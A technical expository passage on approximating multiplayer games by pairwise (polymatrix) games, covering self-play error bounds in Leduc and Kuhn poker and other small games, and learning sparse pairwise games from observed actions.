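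For each batch, the algorithm SGDecompose starts with all pairwise payoffs at zero and adjusts them by gradient descent. It gives equal weight to two errors, the difference between the pairwise and true payoffs in the match-ups, and the gains from deviating in the separate two-player games. For each pair, it stores one player's payoffs and a constant, and computes the other player's payoffs from these so that the two always have a constant sum. After 200 passes, it reports the largest remaining error of each kind as δ and γ, respectively.

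| | Average over 30 batches | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| γ | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Bound divided by measured vulnerability | 2.51 | 1.89 | 3.05 |

With three players, the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 on average. The measured vulnerability was lower, at about 0.01, or one hundredth of an ante.

The learned profiles were also close to equilibria of Leduc poker itself, with regrets of at most 0.013. Plain CFR reached a regret of at most 0.017 in 10,000 iterations. This was surprising because in 2010 Abou Risk and Szafron had reported a regret of 0.130 after 100 million iterations, and researchers had concluded that CFR did not work on this game.

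However, the vulnerability in these experiments is the most a player could lose to opponents from the same batch, all trained by the same algorithm. It does not cover a human player or an opponent who sets out to do damage. The strategies in a batch were also fairly similar. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the largest difference between the outcomes of two profiles was between 0.21 and 0.26, and the most diverse batch had the highest vulnerability. MacQueen and Wright also measured δ on the match-ups used for fitting, so the error could be larger for a newly trained strategy. But δ does bound the error beyond those 27,000 match-ups when players choose at random among the strategies in the batch, because the error is linear in each player's strategy.

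MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players in Texas hold 'em also stay in a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable pairwise game, and that this is why self-play works there. The full game is far too large to check.

### Pairwise everywhere or only near the learned strategies

Three-player Kuhn poker, with four cards and a single betting round, allows a comparison between the whole game and the learned strategies. The linear program for the whole game is still too large to solve, because each player has 2^16 pure strategies and the program would need more than 800 trillion constraints. But a few strategies are enough for a lower bound on δ. In *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, MacQueen (2023) has player 1 always bet, player 2 either always bet or always pass, and player 3 either copy player 2 or always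 pass. Player 1 then expects 0 if player 2 bets and player 3 copies, 0.5 if player 2 bets and player 3 passes, and 1 in the other two cases. The gap is 0.5, so δ is at least 0.125.

In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) found four profiles with a gap of 4. This raises the lower bound to 1.0, a quarter of the largest payoff in the game. The thesis reports δ between 0.0026 and 0.0044 near strategies learned by CFR. Kuhn poker as a whole is therefore more than 200 times further from a pairwise game than the part of it near those strategies.

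| Game, three players | δ for the whole game | δ near learned strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | at least 1.0 | at most 0.0044 |
| Leduc poker | not computed | at most 0.021 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goofspiel with three cards | 2.5 | not computed |
| Poker with separate pots for each pair | 0 | 0 |

Some of this closeness would appear in any game. The error of a first-order approximation is a product of the opponents' deviations from the point of approximation, so it shrinks quickly when all strategies are similar. In the entry game, if all firms enter with probabilities within 0.05 of 0.7, a pairwise approximation at 0.7 gives the payoff from entering with an error of at most 2 · 0.05² = 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the whole game. A small δ near learned strategies is therefore informative only if those strategies differ substantially from one another. The measured γ adds separate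 information, since similarity alone does not make a profile subgame stable.

Learning can also make a game more pairwise by eliminating bad actions. In MacQueen and Wright's game Bad Card, a dealer gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good cards. The player with the bad card can fold or call. If this player calls, the other two also fold or call, and the player with the bad card wins only if both fold. This condition creates a three-way term in the payoffs, as in the entry game. But folding a good card is dominated, so no-regret learners almost never do it, and without that action the game is exactly pairwise.

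Tiny Hanabi is an example where self-play fails. Player 1 sees which of two hands the dealer has chosen and sends one of two signals to players 2 and 3. Everyone receives 1 if both of them guess the hand and 0 otherwise. Different training runs settle on opposite meanings for the signals, so players from different runs can receive 0 instead of 1. The decomposition gives δ = 0.5 and γ close to 0, and the resulting bound of 1 is correct. The players' total payoff ranges from 0 to 3, so in any constant-total approximation, some player's payoff must be off by at least 0.5 in some outcome. This δ therefore does not show that Tiny Hanabi has strong three-way terms. The three-player coordination game is exactly pairwise, but its total payoff ranges from 2 to 12, so its distance from constant-sum pairwise games is at least 5/3.

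Poker has a constant total, so its distance comes from the three-way terms. Li and Huang traced these terms to the shared pot. In a version where every pair of players settles its own side pot, δ is exactly zero even though all players draw from the same deck, because the other players' cards are random and average out. With a shared pot, the three-way terms remain because the other players' decisions do not average out. In Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes and the highest bid wins, the three-way terms are stronger, and δ is half the largest payoff.

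For such games, bounds based on δ for the whole game are useless. Li and Huang study programs that revise a precomputed poker strategy during play, and bound how much a revision can increase the largest regret. One version of their bound includes the term 2nδ. In three-player Kuhn poker this term is at least 6, but payoffs range from −2 to 4, so no regret can exceed 6. In a test on 162 revisions in small random games, 143 of the revisions were safe. At a tolerance of 0.02, two revisions passed under this version of the bound, and 104 passed under a version that computes the opponents' best replies directly. No harmful revision passed under either version.

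Measurements of this kind are still rare. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) reviews two studies in which group interactions promote cooperation, and points out that neither was set up to test whether pairwise games could produce the same behaviour. One of them compares its results with only one particular pairwise game. To show that three-way terms are necessary, a study would have to compare its results with every pairwise game, as the linear program for δ does.

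### Learning a pairwise game from observed play

So far the payoffs of the original game were known, but often an observer sees only people's actions, such as senators' votes, and wants to infer a game that explains them. Ghoshal and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity*, showed how to infer such a game when the true game is pairwise and each player has few neighbours.

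Their data are independent observations of all players' actions. They assume that every pure equilibrium is more likely to appear than any combination of actions that is not an equilibrium. This would be true, for example, if the observer saw a random equilibrium with each player's action misrecorded independently with a small probability.

The method uses logistic regression to predict each player's action from everyone else's. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its estimated payoff, which is a sum over pairs of players. A penalty on the size of each pair's payoff matrix sets many of these matrices entirely to zero, and the player's neighbours are those whose matrices remain nonzero. The method never computes an equilibrium, so it runs in polynomial time even though finding equilibria of pairwise games is hard.

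Let p be the number of players, m the largest number of actions and d the largest number of neighbours. Ghoshal and Honorio proved that a number of observations of order

m⁴ d⁴ log(pd)

is enough, with high probability, to learn a game whose pure equilibria are approximate equilibria of the true game. If equilibrium actions are better than the alternatives by a sufficient margin, the learned game has exactly the same pure equilibria. They also proved that every method needs at least on the order of d log(pm) observations. Both numbers grow only logarithmically with the number of players, but the upper bound increases sixteenfold when the number of neighbours doubles, while the lower bound roughly doubles.

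In graphical games, payoffs can depend on neighbours' actions in any way. For these games, Honorio (2016) found in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* that the number of observations needed grows slightly faster than the number of players when each player has few neighbours. The two results rest on different assumptions, but they suggest that the pairwise form requires less data as well as less computation.

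The learned game may match the true one only in its equilibria. Different graphs and payoffs can produce the same pure equilibria, so the observations do not determine who influences whom.

The theorem does not apply if the true game has three-way terms. Suppose the observations come from the parity game, with its four pure equilibria equally likely and the same noise for every player. Any two players' actions are then statistically independent, so the regression estimates approach zero as the data grow, and the method learns a game in which every profile is an equilibrium. The method can learn the correct pure equilibria of the entry game, because the pairwise version has the same three equilibria. The two versions therefore produce identically distributed observations under this noise model, so no amount of data can reveal the three-way term.
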